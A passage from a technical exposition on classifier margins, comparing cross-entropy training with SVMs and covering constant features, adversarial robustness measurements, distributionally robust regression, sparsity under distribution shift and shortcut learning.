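The weight vector therefore splits into a part u perpendicular to all the rₖ and a part along them with squared length B² Σ Δₖ². The constant directions cancel in every difference xᵢ − zⱼ, so u alone satisfies u·(xᵢ − zⱼ) ≥ 2. The SVM's weight vector is the shortest that does so and has length 1/γ, so ||u|| ≥ 1/γ. Measured perpendicular to the boundary, the closest examples of the two classes are 2/||w|| apart, so at least one of them is within 1/||w|| of the boundary. Substituting the two parts of ||w||² gives the bound.

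For the SVM, the derivative with respect to the free offset gives Σ μᵢ = Σ νⱼ instead, so w·rₖ = 0. An SVM with a free offset thus gives zero weight to any feature that was constant in training. More directly, moving the weight on a constant feature into b changes no training score and makes w shorter, so the shortest possible w has zero weight on that feature.

That argument does not depend on the hinge loss. Logistic regression with a penalty on ||w||² and none on b also ignores constant features, while an SVM that penalises b² reaches the same tilted boundary as gradient descent. Nar and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that an SVM loses margin when its boundary has to pass through the origin. The example compares two treatments of the offset, and each can be used with either loss.

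Nar and colleagues also warned that a poor margin becomes more likely as the number of constant directions grows, but the size of the constants matters too. By Pythagoras, Σ Δₖ² is the squared distance from the origin to the flat surface that contains the data. A single pixel that is always 255 therefore adds much more to this sum than a thousand pixels that are always 0, which add nothing.

Real data are seldom exactly constant in any direction, and a corollary in the same paper is meant to cover data that lie only near a flat surface. It allows one class to lie at or above Δₖ and the other at or below it, and limits the margin to at most 1/√(B² Σ Δₖ²). The corollary is false as stated. In the worked example, the second coordinate separates the classes at Δ = 20, which would limit the margin to 1/200, but the margin is about 1/10. The proof squares the inequality w·rₖ ≥ BΔₖ, which is valid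 only if BΔₖ is not negative.

A little variation in the first coordinate can remove the problem in the limit. If each of the two examples becomes a pair with first coordinates 0.95 and 1.05, minimising ||w||² + b² gives the SVM solution, w = (0, 1) and b = −20, with a margin of 1. With 0.99 and 1.01 instead, the margin is still only about 0.10. Gradient descent may also take a long time to benefit from this variation, because the difference between w₁ and b changes only through the first coordinate's small deviations from 1.

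### Centring the data

Subtracting the mean, (1, 20), moves the examples to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The cross-entropy limit is then w = (0, 1) with b = 0, and the margin is 1 again. The two problems have the same solution when the SVM boundary passes through the origin, because the SVM solution then has b = 0 and the penalty on b is zero.

Centring on the mean makes every Δₖ zero, so the boundary no longer tilts into constant directions, but the SVM boundary may still not pass through the origin. For example, suppose a single measurement has nine examples of class −1 at −1 and one example of class +1 at 9, so the mean is already 0. The SVM boundary is at 4, five units from each class. Minimising w² + b² instead gives w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which puts the boundary at 1, only two units from the larger class. Theorem 1 does not capture this loss of margin, because it only accounts for margin lost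 in constant directions.

Appending a larger constant also helps. With 10 in place of 1, the same offset adds a hundredth as much to the squared norm of the weights, and the margin in the original example rises from 0.1 to 0.98 without centring.

### Low-rank features in a neural network

These results are about linear classifiers. A neural network's last layer is also a linear classifier, applied to the network's features, so Nar and colleagues examined the 84 features of a four-layer convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. After training by gradient descent with momentum, the features of the training images lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam, or with batch normalisation (which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch), 20 directions captured almost all the variance. The features therefore barely varied in most directions, and Nar and colleagues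 concluded that the feature margin was probably small.

They also proved that if the features come from a linear layer whose weights start at zero, gradient descent never raises that layer's rank above 1. But this case doesn't lead to the poor margin they were trying to explain. The features of every input lie on a single line through the origin, so all the Δₖ are zero, and no change an attacker makes to the image can move its features off that line.

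The measured network is less restricted because it has nonlinear units and an altered image's features could leave the subspace that contains the training features. The link to a small margin is still incomplete because Theorem 1 requires the features to lie far from the origin in the constant directions and the offset to be large. Counting dimensions does not establish either condition.

### Differential training

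As a remedy, Nar and colleagues proposed differential training, which applies the loss to pairs of examples from opposite classes. For a linear classifier they minimised

Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − zⱼ))).

Taking differences removes the offset and every other constant direction. In the worked example the only difference is (0, 2), which has the same direction as the SVM solution. Applying the theorem of Soudry and colleagues to the differences proves that gradient descent converges to the SVM's direction in general. One can then place the boundary halfway between the classes. The loss is still logistic, so for linear classifiers this fix keeps cross-entropy.

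The same loss failed on neural networks. It could produce a wide feature margin, but the input margin remained small, because nothing stopped the earlier layers from turning a tiny change in the image into a large change in its features. Nar and colleagues then switched to a squared loss on pairs,

Σᵢ Σⱼ (w·φ(xᵢ) − w·φ(zⱼ) − 1)²,

where φ(x) stands for the features of x. This is not an SVM loss, because unlike the hinge loss it penalises a gap between two scores for being larger than 1 as well as for being smaller.

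They compared differential training with cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 images of planes and horses. Both networks classified every training image correctly, and test accuracy was 93.65 per cent with cross-entropy and 94.65 per cent with differential training. The networks differed much more under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. Small changes made the cross-entropy network misclassify images, but the other network usually misclassified them only after much larger changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave a similar gap. With differential training, accuracy was also almost the same on adversarial examples made from training images as on those made from test images.

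The experiment supports the narrow claim that ordinary cross-entropy training left this network's boundary closer to the images than it had to be. It doesn't isolate the cause, because the two runs differed in both the use of pairs and the shape of the loss. Nar and colleagues partly credited the squared loss, which they expected to keep the features from changing too quickly with the input. They also wrote that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss". When features are low-rank, cross-entropy and other common losses leave some directions in weight space without any penalty.

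### Directions that receive no training at all

A feature that is always 0 in training causes a different problem. Its Δ is zero, so the offset cannot tilt the boundary towards it. But the gradient for its weights is also zero at every step, so they keep their random initial values. In a linear classifier, the influence of these values slowly shrinks as the other weights grow.

For networks the leftovers can matter a great deal, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed. They studied networks with d inputs and m hidden units, trained only in the first layer with the logistic loss, on data that were zero in ℓ of the d directions. (Any flat subspace through the origin can be rotated into this form.) At a given data point where k hidden units are active, the slope of the network's output in the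 unused directions is, with high probability, at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35, regardless of the number of inputs. A typical input in this setting has a length of about √d, while the scores of the closest examples grow only to around log² d before the gradient becomes too small for further progress. Changing the input by about log² d is therefore enough to flip the prediction, and for large d this change is tiny compared with the input. The same direction works for every data point. The proof that such a change exists requires far more unused directions than hidden units, so it does not cover very wide networks.

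Melamed and colleagues proposed two remedies that keep the cross-entropy loss. Training can start with smaller weights, or it can include an L2 penalty, which multiplies the unused weights by a factor slightly below 1 at each step until they are negligible. They tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network and MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. The change moved the boundary farther from the data in the unused directions and made almost no difference within the data's own subspace.

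The boundary lies close along a direction that is useless for classification only if the training data also varies too little along it for training to correct the weights. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) seems to contradict the idea that the boundary can be close in such directions. In its experiment on synthetic data, the network's margin was much smaller along the direction that distinguished the classes than along any other, and the paper concludes that networks become invariant to directions that don't help classification. The results probably differ because the other directions in that experiment contained random noise. A network that relied on them would have misclassified training examples, so training tended to remove their influence. Relying on a constant direction causes no such errors, so training isn't pushed to remove its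 influence.

### How the distance changes during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) measured the average distance from 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images to the decision boundary after every epoch. They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest point on the resulting flat boundary, and repeats this until the prediction changes. The distance it finds is an upper bound, since the boundary may be closer in another direction.

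With a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the average distance from the images to the decision boundary jumped after the first epoch, then fell for most of the 40 epochs shown and never returned to its peak. The distance was about the same for training and test images. On MNIST the decline was small but visible. The abstract also lists CIFAR-10, but an appendix defers those results to a future version, so the published evidence covers only the two easier datasets.

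Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples made by PGD, keeping the architecture and the cross-entropy loss. On Fashion-MNIST the decline was much weaker, and on MNIST the average distance rose slightly and ended nearly twice as large as after standard training. Cross-entropy can therefore produce a more distant boundary when the training inputs vary in the directions an attacker would use. This resembles the worked example, where a variation of 0.05 was enough to restore the full margin.

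The average margin can fall while the minimum margin grows. Wu and Yu showed this in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* with logistic regression on the zeros and ones of MNIST, which are linearly separable. The minimum margin rose towards the SVM's, as the theorem predicts, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and then kept falling.

There is a simple reason to expect this. With equally many examples in each class, the average margin of a linear classifier, counting errors as negative distances, is

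w·(m₊ − m₋)/(2||w||),

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two classes. It is largest when w points from one mean to the other. If the weights start at zero, every example initially pulls equally hard, so the first step of gradient descent goes in exactly this direction. The average margin is then at its maximum after a single step, and any later turn towards the hardest examples lowers it.

Wu and Yu also compared the full distribution of margins and found that it approached the SVM's as training went on. The low average is therefore a property of the maximum-margin boundary itself. They argued that the average is a better guide to robustness than the minimum, and reported the same opposite trends in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The network measurements are less certain because Wu and Yu estimated each distance from the steepest slope among randomly sampled points near the image,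 and such a sample can miss a steeper one.

In Lyu and Li's experiments, by contrast, longer training moved the boundary away from both training and test images. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Their theory applies only once the network classifies every training example correctly, and their runs on MNIST lasted thousands of epochs. The Fashion-MNIST network was still making training errors after 40 epochs, and each newly corrected image starts out right next to the boundary, which lowers the average distance. But Mickisch and colleagues wrote that the decline continued when they trained for longer, so timing may not explain all of it.

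Even where the boundary does move away from the training data, it can take impractically long. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed perhaps the smallest nonlinear case, a network with two ReLU units trained on one example of class −1 at −1 and one of class +1 at 1. Once gradient descent has brought the loss low enough for the network to classify both examples correctly, the boundary converges to the best position, 0, where the input margin is at its maximum of 1.

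The first unit computes w₁x + b₁ when that is positive, and the second does the same with w₂ and b₂ and counts negatively. Each unit soon responds only to its own example, and the boundary is then at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

From that point on, w₁ and b₁ grow by equal amounts, so their difference stays fixed, much as w₁ and b stayed equal in the worked example. For the second unit, w₂ + b₂ stays fixed. The numerator therefore tends to a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only as log t. Except for a negligible set of starting points, the remaining error shrinks no faster than 1/log t. Smorodinsky and colleagues used the exponential loss but note that the logistic loss has the same tail. They think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible, but they did not prove it.

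### Does very long training make networks robust?

Some experiments seemed to show that longer training does eventually make networks robust to adversarial attacks. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that networks become resistant to PGD attacks long after their test accuracy has levelled off, and calls this delayed robustness. In one run, accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary accuracy after 200,000.

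Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, proposed that the boundary can lie close to the data because gradient descent is slow to learn features that vary little. In their illustration, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but hummingbirds and large insects overlap, and only the presence of a beak tells them apart. Because wing length varies widely, gradient descent has to take small steps to remain stable, and these steps are too small to learn the weight on the beak quickly. In their analysis of logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of steps needed grows with the square of the ratio between the two features' spreads, so a feature with a tenth of the spread takes about a hundred times as long. Until the model learns the weight on the beak, the boundary slants between the two classes and passes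 close to both. The SVM is the solution of a convex problem, so it does not depend on how fast gradient descent learns each feature.

Haldar and colleagues supported this with long cross-entropy runs. After 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ordinary images classified about 60 per cent of test images correctly under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. This result is suspect because it is higher than the 47 per cent they quote for a network trained on adversarial examples. The gains disappeared when they added batch normalisation, and they attributed this to its bias towards uniform margins.

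However, a failed attack doesn't prove that the boundary is far away. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the late gains and traced most of them to numerical errors. Cross-entropy training keeps increasing the scores, and once the correct class leads by about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds e^(−104) to zero. The gradient of the loss is then zero too, so PGD has no direction in which to move the image. The network appears robust, although its boundary may be as close as before.

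Van den Beemt and colleagues tested this by rescaling the scores before attacking, which restored the gradient, and by repeating the training with 64-bit numbers. For a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the rescaled attack was far more successful than ordinary PGD, and the late gain never appeared in the 64-bit run. On CIFAR-10, a larger network with skip connections had sudden gains against PGD, but the rescaled attack left it with almost no correct predictions. Extra precision only delayed the apparent gains there, because the scores grew fast enough to exceed the 64-bit range too.

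They did not attack the networks of Haldar and colleagues, but those networks had much in common with theirs. Both sets were trained with cross-entropy and Adam, had a training loss near zero for most of the run, and showed gains that vanished with batch normalisation. The reported 60 per cent is therefore weak evidence about where the boundary was. The argument about slow learning in low-variance directions is unaffected because it does not rely on PGD.

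Some late robustness may be real. The MNIST networks of van den Beemt and colleagues kept part of their gain even under the strongest attacks if their loss had been unstable for a period during training. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also reports robustness that emerges late in training, measured with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is much less likely than PGD alone to overestimate robustness. One of its networks was again a small MNIST network, and the attack could change each pixel by only 0.03, half the limit van den Beemt and colleagues used.

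## What a wide margin guarantees under a shift, and what it does not

A decision boundary far from the training data protects the classifier against a narrow range of shifts, whichever training method put it there. Cross-entropy can provide a version of this protection too.

### The displacement guarantee

Take a linear classifier that gets every training example right with a geometric margin of at least γ. The score margin of an example x with label y is then at least γ||w||. If the example moves by δ, its score margin becomes

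y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at least −||w|| ||δ||, so the new score margin is at least ||w||(γ − ||δ||), which is positive whenever ||δ|| < γ. Every training example therefore keeps its predicted label under any displacement shorter than γ, even if each one moves in a different direction. No larger guarantee is possible, because moving the closest example a distance γ straight towards the boundary puts it on the boundary.

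The same holds for a curved boundary, since a straight path shorter than γ cannot reach it. For a neural network, γ has to be the input margin. A feature margin of γ gives a guarantee only with a bound on how much the earlier layers can stretch a displacement. If they stretch it by at most a factor of L, no input displacement shorter than γ/L can change the predicted class.

The guarantee covers only training examples. A new input at distance s from a training example of the same class is guaranteed a margin of only γ − s, and none if s exceeds γ. With enough data, most new inputs have a close neighbour in the training set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved this by dividing the input space into cells in which any two inputs are within a distance c of each other. For inputs in a unit cube and c = 0.1, this takes about 200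 cells per class in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in ten, and the proof needs many more examples than cells.

The guarantee also applies only to Euclidean distance. If noise changes each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by up to ε, the Euclidean length of the change can reach 28ε, so the guarantee holds only for ε below γ/28. Sliding the digit sideways by one pixel can also produce a large Euclidean change, although the picture looks the same to a person.

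The margin γ can't exceed half the distance between the two closest examples of opposite classes. When a shift is longer than γ, its direction determines whether it can change the prediction. A shift parallel to a flat boundary never changes it, however long the shift is, while one towards the boundary may cause an error as soon as it exceeds γ. The guarantee covers only the predicted label, so if a shift changes the correct label, a wide margin helps to preserve a prediction that is now wrong.

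### Changing the units changes the widest boundary

Euclidean distance combines changes in different features, so it depends on their units. Suppose the training set has one object of class −1, which is 1 metre long and weighs 1 kilogram, and one of class +1, which is 2 metres long and weighs 2 kilograms. With lengths in metres, the SVM boundary is length + weight = 3. With lengths in centimetres, the examples differ by 100 in length and by 1 in weight, and the boundary is almost exactly length = 150. An object of 1.2 metres and 2 kilograms is therefore classified as +1 when length is in metres and as −1 when it is in centimetres.

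Shivaswamy and Jebara (2010), in *Maximum Relative Margin and Data-Dependent Regularization*, point out that rotating the data leaves the SVM solution unchanged but stretching the data changes it. On separable data, gradient descent on cross-entropy is also sensitive to stretching, because it tends towards a maximum-margin boundary. When the classes overlap, logistic regression without a penalty generally gives the same boundary whatever units the features are measured in, since the weights rescale to compensate.

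Whether a margin is wide therefore depends on which displacements are counted as equally large. Xu and colleagues note that the usual penalty on ||w|| treats disturbances as equally large in every direction, and they use this to explain why rescaling features to similar variances often helps. For protection against a shift, the natural unit for each feature is the size of its expected shift. If lengths may be off by 1 centimetre and weights by 100 grams, lengths would be measured in centimetres and weights in units of 100 grams.

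These sizes may not be measurable from the training data. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, but this measures only variation already in the data. Rescaling by variance can even make the problem worse, because magnifying a feature that barely varied in training also magnifies any later shift in that feature.

### The SVM as protection against a worst case

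The proof of the displacement guarantee contains a useful fact: the worst displacement of length r lowers an example's score margin by exactly r||w||. Xu and colleagues used it to show that a soft-margin SVM is already a robust method. They imagined an adversary who may move the training examples before anyone computes the loss, as long as the lengths of all the displacements add up to at most c. If the data are not linearly separable, the worst total hinge loss the adversary can cause is

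Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c||w||,

where mᵢ is the score margin of example i before the move.

Moving an example by d raises its hinge loss by at most d||w||, because the slope of the hinge loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude. An adversary with a total budget of c can therefore raise the summed loss over all examples by at most c||w||. It reaches this limit by using its whole budget to push one misclassified example farther onto the wrong side, where the hinge loss rises at its full slope. Data that are not separable always contain such an example.

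The SVM objective usually penalizes ||w||² instead of ||w||, but the two penalties give the same solutions when their strengths are suitably matched. On separable data, the formula is only an upper bound on the worst-case hinge loss. For example, if every score margin is 2, ||w|| is 1 and c is 0.5, no allowed displacement brings any score margin below 1.5. The hinge loss therefore stays at zero, while the formula gives 0.5.

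Because all the examples share one budget, this guarantee suits scattered disturbances better than a shift that affects every input at once. With 1,000 examples, c = 10 allows the adversary to move one example by 10, or all of them by 0.01 each. A new scanner that moves every image by a distance of 1 would require a budget of 1,000. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because letting every example move by c independently can require a penalty 1,000 times as strong, which they considered too conservative.

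For a kernel SVM, the adversary moves the examples in the transformed space. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−||x − x′||²/(2σ²)), moving an input by d moves its transformed version by at most d/σ, so a margin of γ in the transformed space protects against input displacements shorter than σγ. For the same γ, a narrower kernel (smaller σ) gives less protection.

### The same protection from cross-entropy

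The argument used only one property of the hinge loss, its limited slope, apart from the last step. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size either. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, proved the matching result. Their adversary can replace the training distribution with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε. This distance is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If labels cannot change, the worst average logistic loss is

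(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + ε||w||.

Minimising this is ordinary logistic regression with a norm penalty, where the strength of the penalty equals the size of the shift it protects against. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) extended the result to other losses, showing that the hinge loss, a smoothed version of it and the logistic loss all gain the same penalty term, ε||w||.

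The logistic loss reaches its steepest slope only at infinity, so the adversary can only approach the worst case, by moving a tiny share of the probability extremely far. Suppose every example has a score margin of 2, with ||w|| = 1 and ε = 0.5. Every row below except the first shows a shift with an average displacement of about 0.5.

| What moves towards the boundary | Average logistic loss | Error rate |
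|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.127 | 0% |
| All examples, by 0.5 | 0.201 | 0% |
| A quarter of the examples, by just over 2 | 0.268 | 25% |
| One per cent of the examples, by 50 | 0.606 | 1% |

The formula gives 0.627 as the worst possible loss. The loss in the last row is close to that with very few errors, while the shift that causes the most errors raises the loss much less. A low worst-case loss is therefore not the same as a low worst-case error rate.

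The geometric margin gives a simpler bound on errors. If every training example is on the correct side with a geometric margin of at least γ, any part of the distribution that ends up on the wrong side must have moved at least γ. An average displacement of ε can therefore cause errors on at most a fraction ε/γ of inputs, which is 25 per cent in the example. This extends the displacement guarantee to shifts that move a few inputs much farther than γ. For classifiers with unequal margins, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derived a linear program that computes the worst-case error rate.

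The protection thus comes from reaching a low loss with a short weight vector. It does not require the hinge loss, although penalised hinge loss and penalised cross-entropy generally choose different boundaries. Under plain cross-entropy, ||w|| keeps growing on separable data. For any fixed ε, the worst-case loss then grows too, even while the bound on the error rate falls. Longer training can therefore make a classifier more robust in terms of errors while making it less robust in terms of loss.

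Training a classifier to withstand large shifts can make it ignore its input. With one class at 0 and the other at 10, penalised logistic regression sets the weight w to zero once ε exceeds 2.5, and the hinge-loss version does so once ε exceeds 5. Putting a cow on sand changes a large part of the picture, so an ε that allows for this could easily be large enough to set w to zero.

These results also assume that labels never change, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider unrealistic in most applications. In their more general version, the adversary can also flip labels, and each flip counts as much as moving the input a distance κ. Flipping the label of an example with score margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m, so the adversary does the most damage by flipping the examples that the classifier gets right most confidently. The robust objective therefore penalizes very large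 score margins, which belong to the examples farthest from the boundary.

The radius ε also has to allow for the training set being only a sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that a large enough radius covers the true distribution with high probability. However, with n features and a large number N of training examples, that radius shrinks only as N^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many examples, which is 1,024 times for 10 features and about 10²³⁶ times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Their later paper gives a bound that largely avoids this problem by restricting the weights in advance, but ε must still cover any real shift in addition to the sampling error.

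A linear classifier can be very confident about an input far from all the training data, because its score grows with distance from the boundary. A wide margin does not prevent this. The most conservative version of the method that Liu and Ziebart study multiplies the score by the ratio of the input's density in training to its density in use, which pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half where training data are scarce. For given weights, this changes the confidence but does not move the boundary. With many features, the predictions can become too uncertain to be useful.

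### When the midpoint is the wrong place

The maximum-margin boundary is equally far from the nearest examples of each class, which makes sense if both classes may move equally far. But suppose that, on a single measurement, class −1 has examples at 0, 2 and 4, and class +1 has three examples at 10. The SVM puts the boundary at 7, so it assigns a new reading of 8 to class +1. That reading more plausibly belongs to class −1, because class −1 already varies by 4 units and class +1 does not vary at all.

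*Escaping the Convex Hull with Extrapolated Vector Machines* (Haffner, 2001) proposes a method that takes this into account. The method extends the line between any two examples of the same class, at each end, by η times the distance between them, and requires the extended line to stay on the correct side of the boundary. With η = 1, class −1 reaches up to 8, class +1 stays at 10, and the boundary moves to 9.

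With more features, the method can change the direction of the boundary as well. For each direction w of length 1, it computes

gap between the classes − η × (width of class −1 + width of class +1),

with all three measured along w, and picks the direction that makes this largest. With η = 0 it is the hard-margin SVM. In the example, the gap is 6 and the widths are 4 and 0, which leaves 2, the distance between 8 and 10.

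Haffner tested the method on MNIST with a polynomial kernel of degree 4. With one classifier for each pair of digits, the new method made 110 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 135 for the SVM. Some of this improvement may have come from stopping early, since Haffner ran the SVM almost to convergence but not the new method. Haffner also compared the two methods at the same stage of optimisation, using one classifier for each digit against all the others. The new method reduced the errors from 127 to 112 at an early stage and from 117 to 110 at a later one.

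The gains were measured on an ordinary test set, so they are evidence about new inputs from the training distribution and not about a shift. A related method did not significantly improve results on three other tasks where the best SVM had to allow margin violations. Haffner wrote that there was still no justification of when and why the method generalises.

The relative margin machine of Shivaswamy and Jebara limits the spread of all the scores together. It adds to the SVM the constraint that |w·x + b| may not exceed B for any training example. If there are no margin violations, the closest examples have a score margin of 1, so the farthest can be at most B times as far from the boundary as the closest. A large enough B gives the ordinary SVM.

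For example, let class −1 have examples at (−10, 0) and (−2, 0), and class +1 at (2, 1) and (10, 1). Each class lies on its own line, and the two lines are parallel, but the SVM separates the classes mostly by the first feature because the gap between them happens to be larger along it. The SVM's scores reach 4.76 in absolute value, so any bound B below 4.76 changes the solution, and B = 1 makes the boundary parallel to the two lines.

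| | SVM | Relative margin machine, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 4x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 | x₂ = 0.5 |
| Geometric margin | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| New example of class −1 at (3, 0) | Wrong | Right |
| Training examples after x₂ rises by 0.6 | All right | All of class −1 wrong |

If inputs later spread farther along the two lines, the relative margin machine does better despite its smaller margin, but the SVM does better if the second feature drifts, as the displacement guarantee implies. The SVM's tendency to rely on widely spread features is riskier when such a feature is a shortcut.

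On MNIST, Shivaswamy and Jebara trained a classifier for each pair of digits. Relative margin machines reduced test errors from 156 to 130 with a degree-4 kernel and from 136 to 115 with a degree-7 kernel. They also tested a simpler remedy that penalises the variance of the scores. With 1,000 training examples per classifier and the degree-4 kernel, the SVM made 380 errors, this remedy 341 and the relative margin machine 301.

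In a simulation with two normally distributed classes, they stretched the data along the ideal boundary. The SVM's error rate rose as the stretching increased, while the relative margin machine's stayed low. But they stretched the training and test data in the same way, so this experiment too measured sensitivity to units, not robustness to a shift.

### Features that can change by any amount

The displacement guarantee covers a change in any direction, but only if the change is small. A feature that the classifier ignores can change by any amount without causing an error, provided the correct label does not depend on it either. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) builds a theory of distribution shift on this fact.

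They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. Suppose a k-sparse rule f gives the correct labels, and a learner picks a k-sparse rule h that gets every training example right. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, so A has at most 2k members. Their theorem requires the joint distribution of the features in A to be the same in training and in use. All other features may change arbitrarily. With high probability, h then has an error rate of at most ε in use, given roughly

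(d + k log n)/ε

training examples, where d measures how flexible a rule on k features can be. (The exact bound has an extra logarithmic factor.)

The proof is short. Whether f and h disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, so the probability of a disagreement is the same before and after the shift. Standard learning theory bounds this probability for the training distribution, so the same bound holds after the shift.

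A classifier that fits the training data perfectly can fail after a shift even if the features that determine the correct label keep their distribution. Suppose the label equals x₁, which is 0 or 1, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁ or x₂ is 1, but not both" gets every training example right. If x₂ is always 1 after the shift, the same rule is always wrong. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs whose top-left pixel is always red in training. A network could fit them perfectly and still swap the two labels whenever that pixel is yellow.

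A linear SVM with a free offset avoids this mistake because it gives a constant feature zero weight. For nonlinear rules, a wide margin may not help. If both rules treat a feature as 1 when it exceeds 0.5, the correct rule has a boundary at x₁ = 0.5, and the faulty rule has that boundary and another at x₂ = 0.5. The training inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 0.5 from the nearest boundary under either rule, so the margins are equal. A preference for sparse rules would select the correct rule, because it uses one feature and the faulty rule uses two.

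Sparsity does not help in other cases. If one feature describes the background of a photograph and another the shape of the animal, a classifier that tells cows from camels by background alone is just as sparse as one that uses shape alone. The theorem's guarantee does not cover the background classifier when cows appear on sand, because the joint distribution of background and shape has changed.

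A more general version of the theorem allows some change in A. It requires every event with probability at least ε in use to have had at least r times that probability in training, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/r. If cows on sand make up 0.5 per cent of the training photographs and half of those in use, r is at most 0.01, so the theorem requires at least 100 times as many examples.

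The number of features a rule uses depends on the choice of coordinates, much as the margin depends on units. Aaronson and colleagues therefore proved another version for rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space, whatever the coordinates. A linear classifier depends on a single direction, w. If the correct rule is also linear, with weight vector w*, only the distribution of the inputs' projections onto the plane spanned by w and w* has to stay the same.

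They also trained logistic regression on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on data from Texas. They varied the strength of an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Features with nonzero weight (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
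|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of features rises from 102, accuracy in California hardly changes, while accuracy in Texas falls by more than 9 points. Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association between sparsity and performance after a shift, and they did not check the theorem's condition. Weakening the penalty also increases the total size of the weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed that an L1 penalty protects against shifts measured by the largest change in any one feature, and that a weaker penalty protects only against smaller shifts. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of using fewer features from that of keeping the weights small.

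Aaronson and colleagues list the role of the maximum margin in generalisation under distribution shift as an open problem. For a linear classifier, part of the answer is that changing feature j by s changes the score by wⱼs, so an example keeps its predicted label as long as |wⱼs| is smaller than its score margin. The larger a feature's weight, the less it can change before the label may flip, while a feature with zero weight can change by any amount. It is harder to predict which features a maximum-margin method will weight heavily when several predict the label in training but only some will still do so after the shift.

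## When maximising the margin increases reliance on shortcuts

Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the maximum-margin boundary. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this boundary can depend more on a shortcut than on a stable feature that determines the label. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that cross-entropy leaves too little margin. If they are right, a support vector machine would have the same weakness.

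Using a shortcut makes sense when it adds information, as the background does when the animal in a photograph is blurred. Puli and colleagues studied a more puzzling case, in which the stable feature already predicts every label perfectly and the shortcut adds nothing.

### A wide margin built on a shortcut

In their model, an input has d coordinates and the form (Bz, y, noise). The second coordinate is the stable feature and equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The first is the shortcut, where B sets the scale and z agrees with the label in 90 per cent of training examples. The remaining coordinates are independent standard normal noise. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is always right, however the shortcut changes. Below, "exceptions" means training examples whose shortcut disagrees with their label.

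Two examples show the problem. We set B = 10, multiply each input by its label as before, and leave out the offset. A typical example is (10, 1, 0) and an exception is (−10, 1, √300). The third coordinate stands for all the noise. Its value in the exception, √300 ≈ 17.3, is the typical length of a noise vector with 300 coordinates. All three classifiers below give both examples a score margin of 1.

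| Features used | Weights | Geometric margin | Score of a new exception (−10, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut and noise only | (0.1, 0, 0.115) | 6.5 | −1 |
| All three (maximum margin) | (0.098, 0.023, 0.113) | 6.6 | −0.95 |

The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut to classify the typical example correctly. On the exception, the noise contributes +1.95, which outweighs the shortcut's −0.98. In effect, the classifier has memorised the exception. A new exception has different noise, which in 300 dimensions is almost at right angles to the old noise. The new exception's third coordinate is therefore close to 0, and the classifier gets it wrong.

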